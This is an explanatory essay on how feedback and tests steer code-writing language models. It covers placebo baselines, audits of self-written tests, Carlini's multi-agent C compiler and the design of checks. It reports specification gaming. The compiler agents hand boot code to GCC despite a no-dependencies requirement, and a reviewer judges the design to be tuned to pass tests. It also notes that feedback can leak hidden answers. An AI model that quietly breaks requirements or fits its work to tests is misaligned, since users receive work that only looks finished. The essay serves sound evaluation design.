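In Huang and colleagues' search for optimisers, the score shown in the prompt had little influence on the code the model wrote next. The results still improved because the loop made many attempts and kept the best one. Measuring the effect of feedback therefore requires a baseline that makes the same number of attempts without feedback.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of tasks in one attempt and 60% in a loop of three attempts. Three independent attempts without feedback might already solve 55%, and three attempts with a placebo, feedback that looks real but leaves out the useful information, might solve 56%. The gain then splits as follows:

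loop − one attempt = (independent attempts − one attempt) + (placebo − independent attempts) + (loop − placebo)

Here, 15 of the 20 points come from extra attempts, 1 from the form of the loop (such as having a longer prompt and seeing earlier work), and only 4 from the content of the feedback.

### Tests that a model writes for itself

When a task comes without tests, a model can write its own. Each test needs an input that the task allows and a correct expected output, and the model can get either wrong. The difficulty of knowing the correct output is called the test-oracle problem.

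A self-written test may also contain the same mistake as the program. Suppose the task asks for the median of a list, and the model treats the median of [1, 2, 3, 4] as 2 instead of 2.5. Its program returns 2, its test checks for 2, and the loop accepts the program. More tests from the same model would probably repeat the error. Chen and colleagues describe CoSPlay, a system that addresses this problem by revising a group of programs and a group of tests together, using each group to find faults in the other.

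Liang and colleagues measured how reliable such tests are. They gave two open models (7 and 9 billion parameters) the statement of a programming-contest problem with up to three public examples, and asked for up to three complete tests. For every problem, they also had programs that the contest site had accepted and faulty ones it had rejected.

The models' test inputs were run on three accepted programs for each of 114 external tasks, which came from a collection not used to develop the method. Where all three programs agreed on the output, the 7-billion-parameter model's expected output matched theirs 27.79% of the time and the 9-billion-parameter model's 50.12%. The accepted programs confirmed every test in only 2.53% of the smaller model's replies and 5.07% of the larger model's. A repair loop that required a program to pass all of these tests would often reject a correct one.

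### A gain that disappeared in an audit

A common shortcut is to use a program to generate the expected outputs. For each task, Liang and colleagues picked one accepted program, ran it on the model's inputs and replaced the model's outputs with the program's. This removes the model's output errors but does not check whether the inputs are allowed.

For example, suppose a task is to find the largest of n positive numbers, where n is at least 1, and a test contains an empty list. The chosen program starts with 0 as its maximum, so it prints 0. Another accepted program crashes when it reads the first number. Both are correct on every permitted input. But if a faulty program also crashes on the empty list, the evaluator counts the crash as a bug found and favours the test.

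Liang and colleagues tested a simple form of evolution with this shortcut. The model wrote three inputs, and fixed rules produced six variations on them. The researchers then selected up to three tests that together caught the most faulty programs in one half of the collection, and scored those tests on the other half. With one accepted program as the judge, the share of faulty programs caught was 11.58 percentage points higher than with the three original inputs for the 7-billion-parameter model, and 12.57 points higher for the 9-billion-parameter model.

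They then froze the selected tests and ran them on the other accepted programs. If any of those programs failed or gave a different output, they removed the test without replacing it. The gains fell to 2.12 and 2.18 points. A single additional program was enough to expose most of the false gain, reducing the figures to 3.60 and 3.99.

A disagreement between accepted programs doesn't prove that an input is invalid, because accepted programs can have bugs. So two doctoral students reviewed 300 of the inputs on which the programs had disagreed, without knowing which method had produced them. Liang and colleagues estimate from these reviews that 94.41% of such inputs were invalid and 3.60% were valid, with the reviewers disagreeing about the rest.

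Asking the model three times independently worked better than evolution, though evolution needed only one model call. Both methods had nine candidate inputs, but after the audit the independent calls caught 10.91 and 6.01 percentage points more of the faulty programs. When only one program was used to judge the outputs, evolution had looked slightly better for the 9-billion-parameter model, so this weak oracle changed the ranking as well as the size of the gain. On the external tasks, making nine variations on the public examples without calling a model caught 27.63% of the faulty programs, compared with 23.61% and 21.10% for the independent calls.

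### Scrambled feedback

The variations in that experiment followed fixed rules, so the model never received any results. Liang and colleagues also built a three-round loop that gave it results. In the second and third rounds, the prompt listed the model's earlier inputs, the labels of the faulty programs each input had caught, and the labels of those still uncaught.

The placebo kept the layout and the counts but scrambled which input had caught which program. With two inputs and six faulty programs, the two versions might look like this:

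| | Real feedback | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Caught by input A | 1, 2, 3 | 5 |
| Caught by input B | 4 | 2, 4, 6 |
| Still uncaught | 5, 6 | 1, 3 |

Both versions show that the model's inputs have caught four of the six programs, that one input caught three of them, and that two remain (5 and 6 in the real feedback, 1 and 3 in the placebo). Only the real feedback shows which input caught three.

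The next table shows the share of faulty programs caught after the audit. The held-out tasks are 138 additional problems that Liang and colleagues had not opened during their earlier studies.

| Tasks | Model | Independent calls | Placebo | Real feedback | Real minus placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| External | 7 billion | 23.63% | 17.38% | 17.51% | +0.13 |
| External | 9 billion | 21.18% | 24.42% | 23.92% | −0.50 |
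| Held-out | 7 billion | 42.42% | 31.03% | 33.01% | +1.99 |
| Held-out | 9 billion | 49.91% | 54.37% | 54.66% | +0.28 |

Compared with independent calls, the loop helped the 9-billion-parameter model and hurt the 7-billion-parameter one. The placebo had nearly the same effect as the real feedback. The smaller model seems to have handled the longer prompt poorly. On the external tasks, about a quarter of its replies in the later rounds had a usable format, compared with about four fifths for the larger model.

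Liang and colleagues still call the value of the detailed feedback unresolved. Before the held-out experiment, they chose 2 points as the smallest difference that would matter. They would claim a useful benefit only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay above +2, and no meaningful difference only if it lay between −2 and +2. The interval ran from +0.08 to +3.88 for the 7-billion model and from −1.41 to +2.03 for the 9-billion model, so neither interval met either condition.

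The positive result for the 7-billion-parameter model also depends on how many usable tests the model wrote. It wrote slightly more with real feedback, and when Liang and colleagues equalised the numbers afterwards, the difference fell from +1.99 to −0.30. That correction may go too far, because feedback might help partly by leading the model to write more usable tests. The design also has weaknesses. Liang and colleagues invented the placebo after seeing the external results for real feedback. They also relaxed the entry rule for held-out tasks from 20 faulty programs to 18 because too few tasks qualified, although they made this change before running the models.

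The real feedback also contained little information. The model never saw the faulty programs or their outputs, and it could infer little from the label "5" about what input would catch program 5. In the optical experiments, where the real residuals identified a physical fault, they clearly outperformed a placebo of unrelated numbers.

### Failed tests and generic advice in code repair

A failed test with its input and output is more informative than a label. İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, tested this kind of feedback on three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The experiment used 290 pairs of a model and a short Python exercise that the model had failed in all eight earlier attempts. The model made four new attempts under each condition, and a program had to pass both the ordinary tests and a hidden set to count as solving the exercise.

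| Added to the task description | Solved, out of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 26 |
| The failed program and up to six failed tests | 26 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| The failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| The failed program | 8 |

The placebo was generic advice with as many bullet points as the real list of failed tests, but its statements would fit any programming task.

The content of the feedback mattered here. There were 22 exercises that were solved only with real test failures and 7 that were solved only with the placebo. If the content were irrelevant, each of these 29 cases would be like a coin toss, and the chance of at least 22 favoring real failures would be about 0.4%.

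But the models did just as well when they started again from the task description. İşcan concludes that showing the failed tests mostly made up for the harm done by showing the failed program. A plausible reason is that the old code leads a small model back to the same approach. The longer prompt could also be responsible, since prompts averaged about 1,290 characters with the failed program and 406 without it. Adding only the instruction to write a corrected, different solution had no clear effect.

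Feedback might still save time. With the failed program and tests, 17 of the 26 successes came in the first two attempts, compared with 8 of 26 for fresh attempts. However, the fresh attempts all used the same prompt, so the number of first successes should stay level or fall from one attempt to the next. Instead, it rose from 4 in each of the first two attempts to 7 in the third and 11 in the fourth. That rise must be due to chance, which could also explain much of the apparent speed advantage.

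Showing the failed tests did not visibly encourage the models to satisfy only those tests. Of the 35 exercises where this feedback led to a program that passed the ordinary tests, 26 also had one that passed the hidden tests. For fresh attempts, the figure was 26 of 42.

The result for content is fragile, though. In a separate sample of 60 combinations, the difference between the real failures and the placebo reversed. In later experiments on exercises where the models had come close to a solution, the two most promising kinds of content only tied with their placebos. These models are also far smaller than the ones most people use for programming.

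### What changed with newer models

In 2023, two methods called Self-Refine and Reflexion popularised the idea that a model could improve its work by criticising it. The same year, Jie Huang and others found that models largely could not correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying could make their answers worse. According to Chen and colleagues, nearly all new systems base their criticism on an external signal, such as the result of running the code.

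Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, repeated the comparison with thirteen open models of 1 to 120 billion parameters, including the recent Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 families. A "student" model had up to ten attempts at each problem. It received no feedback, feedback it wrote itself, or feedback from another model acting as teacher. The table shows the gain over the first attempt, in percentage points.

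| Tasks | No feedback | Own feedback | Best teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codeforces programming problems | 17.8 | 23.8 | 35.1 |
| Olympiad mathematics | 20.7 | 24.7 | 36.9 |
| Language puzzles | 7.6 | 9.1 | 17.6 |
| Grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

On the programming problems, the models improved about half as much with no feedback as they did with the best teacher. Their own criticism added 6 points, while a good outside teacher added almost three times as much.

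The large gains without feedback do not show that newer models can correct themselves unaided. In this protocol, a run ends as soon as a verifier finds a correct answer, so the student cannot replace it with a wrong one. Someone without a verifier would have to rely on the model to stop at the right point. The figures for the best teacher are also somewhat inflated, because Cupiał and colleagues chose the best teacher for each student after seeing the results. A strong teacher may also be able to solve the problem itself, in which case its feedback can reveal part of a solution as well as point out errors.

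Gains varied much more between students given the same range of teachers than between teachers given the same range of students, so some models were better at using advice. The experiment included no closed frontier models, which may use feedback better still.

### What the models changed in their programs

In *PROBE*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) looked at the revised programs as well as the success rates. They tested six models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1,651 contest problems in five programming languages. After a failure, a model had up to two chances to revise its program.

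Feedback raised the chance of a correct program by about 5 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from programs that had failed to compile, whose share fell by 4 points. In Rust, which has strict rules, compilation failures fell by 8 points and the share of tests passed rose by 7. The share of programs with wrong outputs also rose by 3 points, evidently because some programs that now compiled gave wrong answers.

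On average, the revised programs were about as similar to human solutions as the first drafts were. Nogueira and colleagues infer that the edits were mostly small and local, such as adding a missing import. A few complete rewrites could leave the average nearly unchanged, but frequent rewrites would probably have changed it.

The messages gave the models little reason to rewrite their programs. If a program did not compile, the model received the compiler's error message, which often identifies the faulty line. For wrong outputs, the model received only a notice that the program had failed the tests and a reminder to print nothing else. The models therefore improved most where the feedback was most specific.

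Nogueira and colleagues did not compare feedback with an equal number of fresh attempts, but their other results allow a rough estimate. Averaged over the six models, five independent programs were about 10 percentage points more likely to include a correct one than a single program was to be correct. Each extra program adds less than the one before, so the first two of the four extra programs must provide at least half of that gain, or about 5 points. Three fresh attempts would therefore have helped at least about as much as one attempt and two revisions.

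Extra attempts cannot replace feedback that provides information the model lacks. In the robot-software translations, for example, feedback helped far more than extra attempts, probably because the error messages revealed details of an unfamiliar framework that a model is unlikely to get right just by trying again.

### What a model falls back on

Without an external signal, a model can rely only on its prior, meaning the programs it tends to write for a given task, and its own judgement of whether a program looks right.

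The prior limits what extra attempts can find. If a model writes the right kind of program once in a thousand attempts, ten attempts have only about a 1% chance of finding it. The programs in Nogueira and colleagues' experiment were not very diverse, which is why drawing five instead of one helped so little. A common fault was brute force, which tries every possibility and becomes too slow on large inputs. Brute force is familiar and easy to write, and the code looks fine until someone runs it on a large input.

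The evidence about judgement is less direct. In an earlier experiment that İşcan describes, a small model used a written list of criteria to choose among its own programs and did no better than random selection. Chen and colleagues also review work by Tan and others on literary translation, in which nine models revised drafts. The revisions improved fluency and style more than accuracy and moved the text towards the way the revising model usually writes. If the same happens with code, a model without feedback will make a program tidier and more conventional without finding its main error. Self-correction still has some value for explicit requirements that the model can check by reading, such as a rule that a function must not change its input.

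PDE-SHARP's advection run without numbers fits this account, though it is only one run. Its judges stayed with the familiar exact solution, which was also a good choice in that case.

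## How to choose feedback that follows the intent

In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, an Anthropic researcher who also worked on *ImpossibleBench*, had language models write a C compiler almost unsupervised. A compiler translates source code into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how sixteen copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked in parallel for two weeks. They had to write the compiler from scratch in the language Rust, without internet access, and it had to be able to compile Linux.

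The project took nearly 2,000 sessions, cost just under $20,000 in model use, and produced 100,000 lines of code. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 for three processor families. It can also build large programs such as the database SQLite, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites.

Nobody told the agents what to do next. Each agent usually picked the next obvious problem, so the direction of the work depended largely on the tests. Carlini says he put most of his effort into the tests and the rest of the agents' environment. He writes that the verifier has to be "nearly perfect, otherwise Claude will solve the wrong problem".

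He built this verifier gradually. He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built open-source programs, and wrote a test for each new kind of mistake he saw the agents make. Near the end, new features kept breaking old ones, so he added automatic checks to prevent this.

Compiling Linux needed a different signal. While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on its own. But compiling Linux is a single task, and all sixteen agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini therefore added a test that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random remainder with the agents' compiler. If the result worked, the bug was not in that remainder. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC and run again. Ten rounds of halving are enough to find one bad file among 1,000.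 Finding pairs of files that failed only in combination took a further search.

### Where the compiler fell short

The compiler still can't build every project, and its own assembler and linker, which turn its output into a finished program, were buggy. The programs it produces run more slowly than those from GCC with all of GCC's optimisations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of the faults, but the fixes often broke something else. (These were the limits of a model from February 2026.)

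Carlini asked for a compiler with no dependencies, but a test that only checks whether Linux starts would accept one that relies on GCC. On ordinary PC processors, Linux starts with a piece of 16-bit code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler produced more than 60 kilobytes for this piece, so it takes a shortcut and hands the piece to GCC.

Chris Lattner, who built the C compiler Clang, read the Claude C Compiler's code. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) writes that several design choices suggest optimisation toward passing tests instead of building general abstractions. He concludes that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

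Regehr (2026) describes tests of the compiler on random C programs from two generators, Csmith and YARPGen, both from his research group. The compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 Csmith programs and 5 of 101 YARPGen programs. Regehr then ran YARPGen repeatedly, cut each failing program down to a few lines and gave it to OpenAI's Codex to repair the compiler. After 11 fixes, the compiler mistranslated none of about 200,000 new YARPGen programs in a night of testing.

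About 200,000 random Csmith programs also produced no failures, although Csmith had played no part in the fixes. This gives 95% confidence that the failure rate for programs of that kind is below about 1 in 67,000. The compiler had therefore been much less specialised to its tests than Lattner feared, at least for the part of C that these generators use. Regehr has no doubt that more bugs remain outside that part.

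### A procedure

The compiler's history suggests a general way to choose feedback:

1. Write down the intent, including requirements that no test covers yet.
2. List programs that would score well and still serve the user badly.
3. For each one, add a check that it fails and a good program passes.
4. Keep at least one check out of the loop, and run it only on the final program.
5. Read the winning code.

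For the compiler, "no dependencies" belongs in the first step. A compiler that hands difficult files to GCC belongs on the second step's list, and running it on a machine without GCC would expose it. Carlini's tests needed GCC for comparison, so this would have to be a separate run. A compiler that handles only the patterns in its test suites also belongs on the list, and compiling random programs with it exposes the problem. Timing the compiled programs would expose a compiler whose output is correct but slow.

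Csmith was the held-out check in Regehr's experiment, much like the withheld measure in OPERA. It was informative because the fixes had come from another source.

Reading the code gets harder as programs grow. Few users will read 100,000 lines, and Regehr says he did not care to understand this compiler. But a reader can search for calls to other programs, stored answers, and branches that check for a specific test input. Lattner read the code and found signs that the tests had influenced its design, but his reading could not show how much work a repair would take. Repairing the bugs that YARPGen could find took 11 fixes.

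### What each kind of check catches

Comparison testing runs several programs on the same input and looks for disagreements, so nobody has to know the right answer in advance. Weiss, Hecking-Harbusch and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Loops and Code Perturbations in LLM-based Software Engineering*, use it when translating C programs into Rust. Their system first returns any compiler errors to the model. Once the translation compiles, a tool runs both versions on a stream of generated inputs and returns any input on which they differ. If the tool finds no such input before a time limit, the translation counts as a success, though Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that this does not prove the translation correct. The translation must also reproduce the original program's bugs, so one that corrected a wrong output would fail.

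Several comparison programs are better than one, because a single program can give a definite answer to an invalid input, as the audit of self-written tests showed. The programs also need to be independent. If three programs each fail on 1% of inputs and their failures are unrelated, all three fail on the same input about once in a million. If they share a faulty formula, they may all give the same wrong answer. On the advection equation, a majority vote among solvers that use PDEBench's scheme would reject the exact solution. Programs written by language models may have more in common than expected, since the models were trained on much of the same code. Lattner found the compiler's design strikingly similar to those of GCC and LLVM, the compiler framework behind Clang.

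A property test checks a rule that must hold for every valid input. Advection has several:

- Doubling the starting profile doubles the result.
- Moving the starting profile by one grid cell moves the result by one cell.
- Running to time 1 and then for one more unit of time gives the same result as running straight to time 2.

Linear interpolation breaks the last rule slightly, because interpolating twice flattens a wave more than interpolating once. But a program that moves the profile at twice the right speed can pass all three tests, and a program that always returns zero passes them too. Property tests can also reject good programs. For example, the exact solution for the sum of two profiles is the sum of their solutions, but a finite-volume scheme that flattens slopes near jumps only approximately obeys this rule, so the test needs a tolerance.

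Constructed problems are built from the manufactured solutions described earlier. For the equation −u″ = f between 0 and 1, with u = 0 at both ends, choosing u = sin(πx) gives f = π² sin(πx). Comparing the solver's output with sin(πx) catches wrong signs, wrong coefficients and boundary errors.

The choice of solution affects which faults a test can catch. With u = x(1 − x), the source term f is 2 everywhere, so a faulty solver that reads f at one point and uses that value throughout would pass. Choosing u = sin(πx) avoids this problem, but a program that receives f = π² sin(πx) can divide by π² and return u without solving the equation. *PDEAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which models write equation solvers, builds 536 of its 645 problems from chosen solutions. It hides those solutions but has to supply the source terms, so some of the answers may be guessable. Reading the code would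 reveal a solver that guesses.

Grid refinement tests whether the error shrinks as fast as it should. If e(h) is the error with grid spacing h, then

order = log₂(e(h) / e(h/2))

If halving the spacing cuts the error from 0.004 to 0.001, a factor of 4, the order is 2. If a method that should have order 2 shows order 1 on a smooth problem, the program probably has a bug, often in how it handles the boundary or the time steps.

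Without an exact solution, the evaluator can compare results from three successively finer grids and check that they move closer together. The other 109 problems in *PDEAgent-Bench* use a very fine numerical solution as the reference, and the benchmark keeps only problems where the second refinement changes the result less than the first. The second change was typically 0.22 times the first. The expected ratio is 0.25 for a second-order method when each refinement halves the grid spacing.

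Refining the grid cannot by itself show that a program is solving the right equation. If an advection solver uses a speed of 0.11 instead of 0.1, its results still converge on finer grids, but at time 2 the profile is 0.02 too far ahead on every grid. Refinement can also reveal errors in reference data. If a solver's results keep converging while its error against PDEBench's stored data stays near 0.001, either the solver has the wrong equation or the stored data are inexact. Testing the solver on a problem with a known answer can show which.

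Generating new inputs for each run catches programs that store answers or handle only familiar cases. One of the 11 bugs in the compiler came from an optimisation that treated many unsigned 32-bit numbers as if they fitted into the signed range, which ends at about 2.1 billion. Tests with small numbers would never reveal it. The method also works on mature software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) used Csmith to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs over three years.

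A generator eventually stops finding bugs, even though some may remain. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020) report that after Csmith had apparently stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, other techniques still found large numbers of them. They explain that each generator has biases that keep it from exercising some parts of a compiler. Inputs also have to be valid. Codex once went badly wrong when a shortened test program did something for which the C standard defines no result, and Regehr noticed and discarded the work.

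A formal specification states the requirement mathematically, so a proof can cover every input. CompCert is a C compiler developed with such proofs. *A clever way to find compiler bugs*, a 2019 blog post, quotes people who had spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert and were impressed by its "apparent unbreakability".

The specification can still leave something out. The sorting checker described earlier requires the right order and the right items, but it doesn't specify how to order ties or how long sorting may take. Similarly, a proof that a compiled program behaves like its source doesn't show how fast the program runs.

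### Three users of the advection equation

The right checks depend on who will use the program. Suppose a loop has produced four advection solvers. The table gives their results at time 2 for the six-period wave used earlier. Lax–Wendroff again stands in for PDEBench's scheme.

| Solver | Difference from stored data | True error | Work to reach time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scheme as the stored data | 0 | 0.0013 | About 410 time steps |
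| Fourier shift | 0.0013 | Rounding only | One transform and its inverse |
| Shift with linear interpolation | 0.0013 | 0.0001 | Two multiplications per grid point |
| Shift to the nearest grid point | 0.0086 | 0.0074 | Copying the list |

Someone who wants to reproduce the benchmark, perhaps to generate more data like it, should use nRMSE against the stored data, which selects the first solver. A program that looks up the stored solutions would also score perfectly, so the final check needs samples that the loop never used. Data for another flow speed would be even better, because a program that reproduces the scheme should match that data too.

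A user who wants the true solution needs profiles with known formulas. These are easy to make for advection, because the exact solution is the same formula shifted by βt. The evaluator can draw the number of periods, the starting position and the time at random. Scoring programs by their error against the exact solution selects the Fourier shift. Smooth waves favor that solver, so the held-out check should also include profiles with corners, where it produces ripples. Grid refinement is a useful check on the interpolating solver, whose error should fall to a quarter each time the grid spacing is halved, but not on the Fourier solver with smooth waves, because rounding errors do not shrink on a finer grid.

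The third user wants a quick preview, such as a picture that updates while someone drags a time slider. The signal should be running time on the user's own machine, counting only programs with an error below 3%. The last solver in the table will probably be the fastest of these. It moves the profile by 205 whole cells instead of 204.8, and this rounding never misplaces the profile by more than half a cell. For a wave with eight periods, the most that PDEBench's starting profiles contain, half a cell means an error of about 2.5%.

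The fastest program returns the starting profile unchanged, and a careless check could accept it. By time 2 the profile has moved a fifth of the way around the domain. For a wave with five periods, that is exactly one wavelength, so the unchanged profile matches the exact solution. At time 1 the wave has moved half a wavelength and the error is 200%, so checking at random times exposes the program.

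The 3% error limit should be a condition, not a term in a combined score. Suppose the score is the speed-up minus ten times the error. For the six-period wave at time 2, a program that returns the profile unchanged has an error of about 118% and loses about 12 points. If it runs 20 times as fast as the baseline, it scores about 8 and still beats an accurate solver that runs 5 times as fast.

### How much the loop should reveal

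After choosing the checks, the designer has to decide how much of each result to show the model. *PDEAgent-Bench* gives detailed diagnostics but hides the answers. A solver passes if it runs, has an error at most ten times that of a baseline solver (or 10⁻⁶, if that is larger), and takes at most three times as long as the baseline. After a failure, the model sees the first 2,000 characters of its program and feedback on the first stage it failed. If the program crashed, the feedback includes the error message. If the solver was too inaccurate or too slow, the feedback may include its measured error or running time, along with general advice. The model never sees the reference values, the baseline's results or the limits.

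With up to three attempts and this feedback, GPT-5.4's pass rate rose from 46.0% to 59.8% with one software library, from 38.0% to 43.7% with a second, and from 19.2% to 26.8% with a third. The feedback mostly helped with errors in the code, and less with poor choices of numerical method. The benchmark included no test of three attempts without feedback, so the extra attempts may account for part of the gain.

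Hiding the limits makes it harder for a model to write a program that only just meets them, but it also removes the information needed to judge whether an error of 0.003 calls for a small adjustment or a new method. A user with a real tolerance in mind may do better to state it, because the intent is then to meet it.

Reference values need more protection, because even error values can leak them. Suppose the hidden answer is a single number and the loop reports the squared error. If a guess of 0 gets 9 and a guess of 1 gets 4, the answer must be 3. A hidden solution on a 50 × 50 grid has 2,500 values, and 2,501 well-chosen guesses would reveal all of them. Three attempts would reveal very little, but a long automated search could reveal a great deal.

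A pass or fail result leaks less information but hides large differences in quality. On *PDEAgent-Bench*'s main library, the average error of GPT-5.4's passing solvers was ten times that of Opus 4.7's. The two models passed different sets of problems, so this is not a fair ranking, but the pass label alone would not show any difference. In the most extreme case, the error limit allowed a relative error of 49%.

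Specific feedback is also easier to act on. In *Toward Non-Expert Customized Congestion Control*, Zhang, Bagheri and Xu (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite the programs that decide how fast a computer sends data over a network. They wanted a live video stream to get enough of a home connection while leaving enough for other traffic. Each program first had to compile and pass a safety check for running inside Linux. Three groups of simulated network tests then checked that it sent data fast enough, left room for other traffic and slowed down when the network kept losing data.

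In an example from Zhang and colleagues, every program compiled and passed the safety check after two rounds of feedback, but some still failed the network tests. They explain that compiler and safety errors name a function or variable, whereas a performance result doesn't show which line to change. This wasn't a controlled comparison, and controlling network traffic may just be harder than fixing a compilation error. Still, their explanation agrees with the optical experiments, where the same residuals helped more with labels than without them.

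Carlini's GCC comparison had the same advantage, because it replaced "Linux doesn't work" with a short list of suspect files. His tests also printed only a few lines and put the details in a log, with the word ERROR and the reason on the same line. An agent could then search the log for errors without having thousands of irrelevant lines in its prompt.

### What extra checks cost

Every added check takes time. In the network experiments, a call to the model took about 40 seconds and simulating each program took about 5 minutes, so testing a pool of five programs one after another would take about 25 minutes per round. Running the quick checks first saves some of this time, as it does with GPU kernels.

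Carlini's tests had a fast option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the cases. Each agent got a different sample and kept it between runs, so it could tell when it had broken something. If the samples are independent, sixteen agents with 10% each cover about 81% of the cases together. With 1% each they cover only about 15%, so the full suite still has to run from time to time.

Adding a check to the loop also makes its result weaker evidence about the final program, because the longer the loop optimises against the check, the more chances it has to find a program that passes for the wrong reason. Adding the check is still worthwhile if it excludes a likely failure.

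This can happen to a held-out check too, even if the model never sees it. A user who runs the loop, tests the winner on the held-out check, and starts again whenever it fails is selecting programs by the held-out result. If each bad program has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 bad winners passes is 64%.

When a program fails a held-out check, it is safer to add that check to the loop's feedback and use a new one to test the next final program. Regehr's tests worked roughly this way. He used YARPGen to find errors for Codex to fix, then tested the result with Csmith. If Csmith had found errors and Codex had fixed them, a fair test of the repaired compiler would have needed a third generator.
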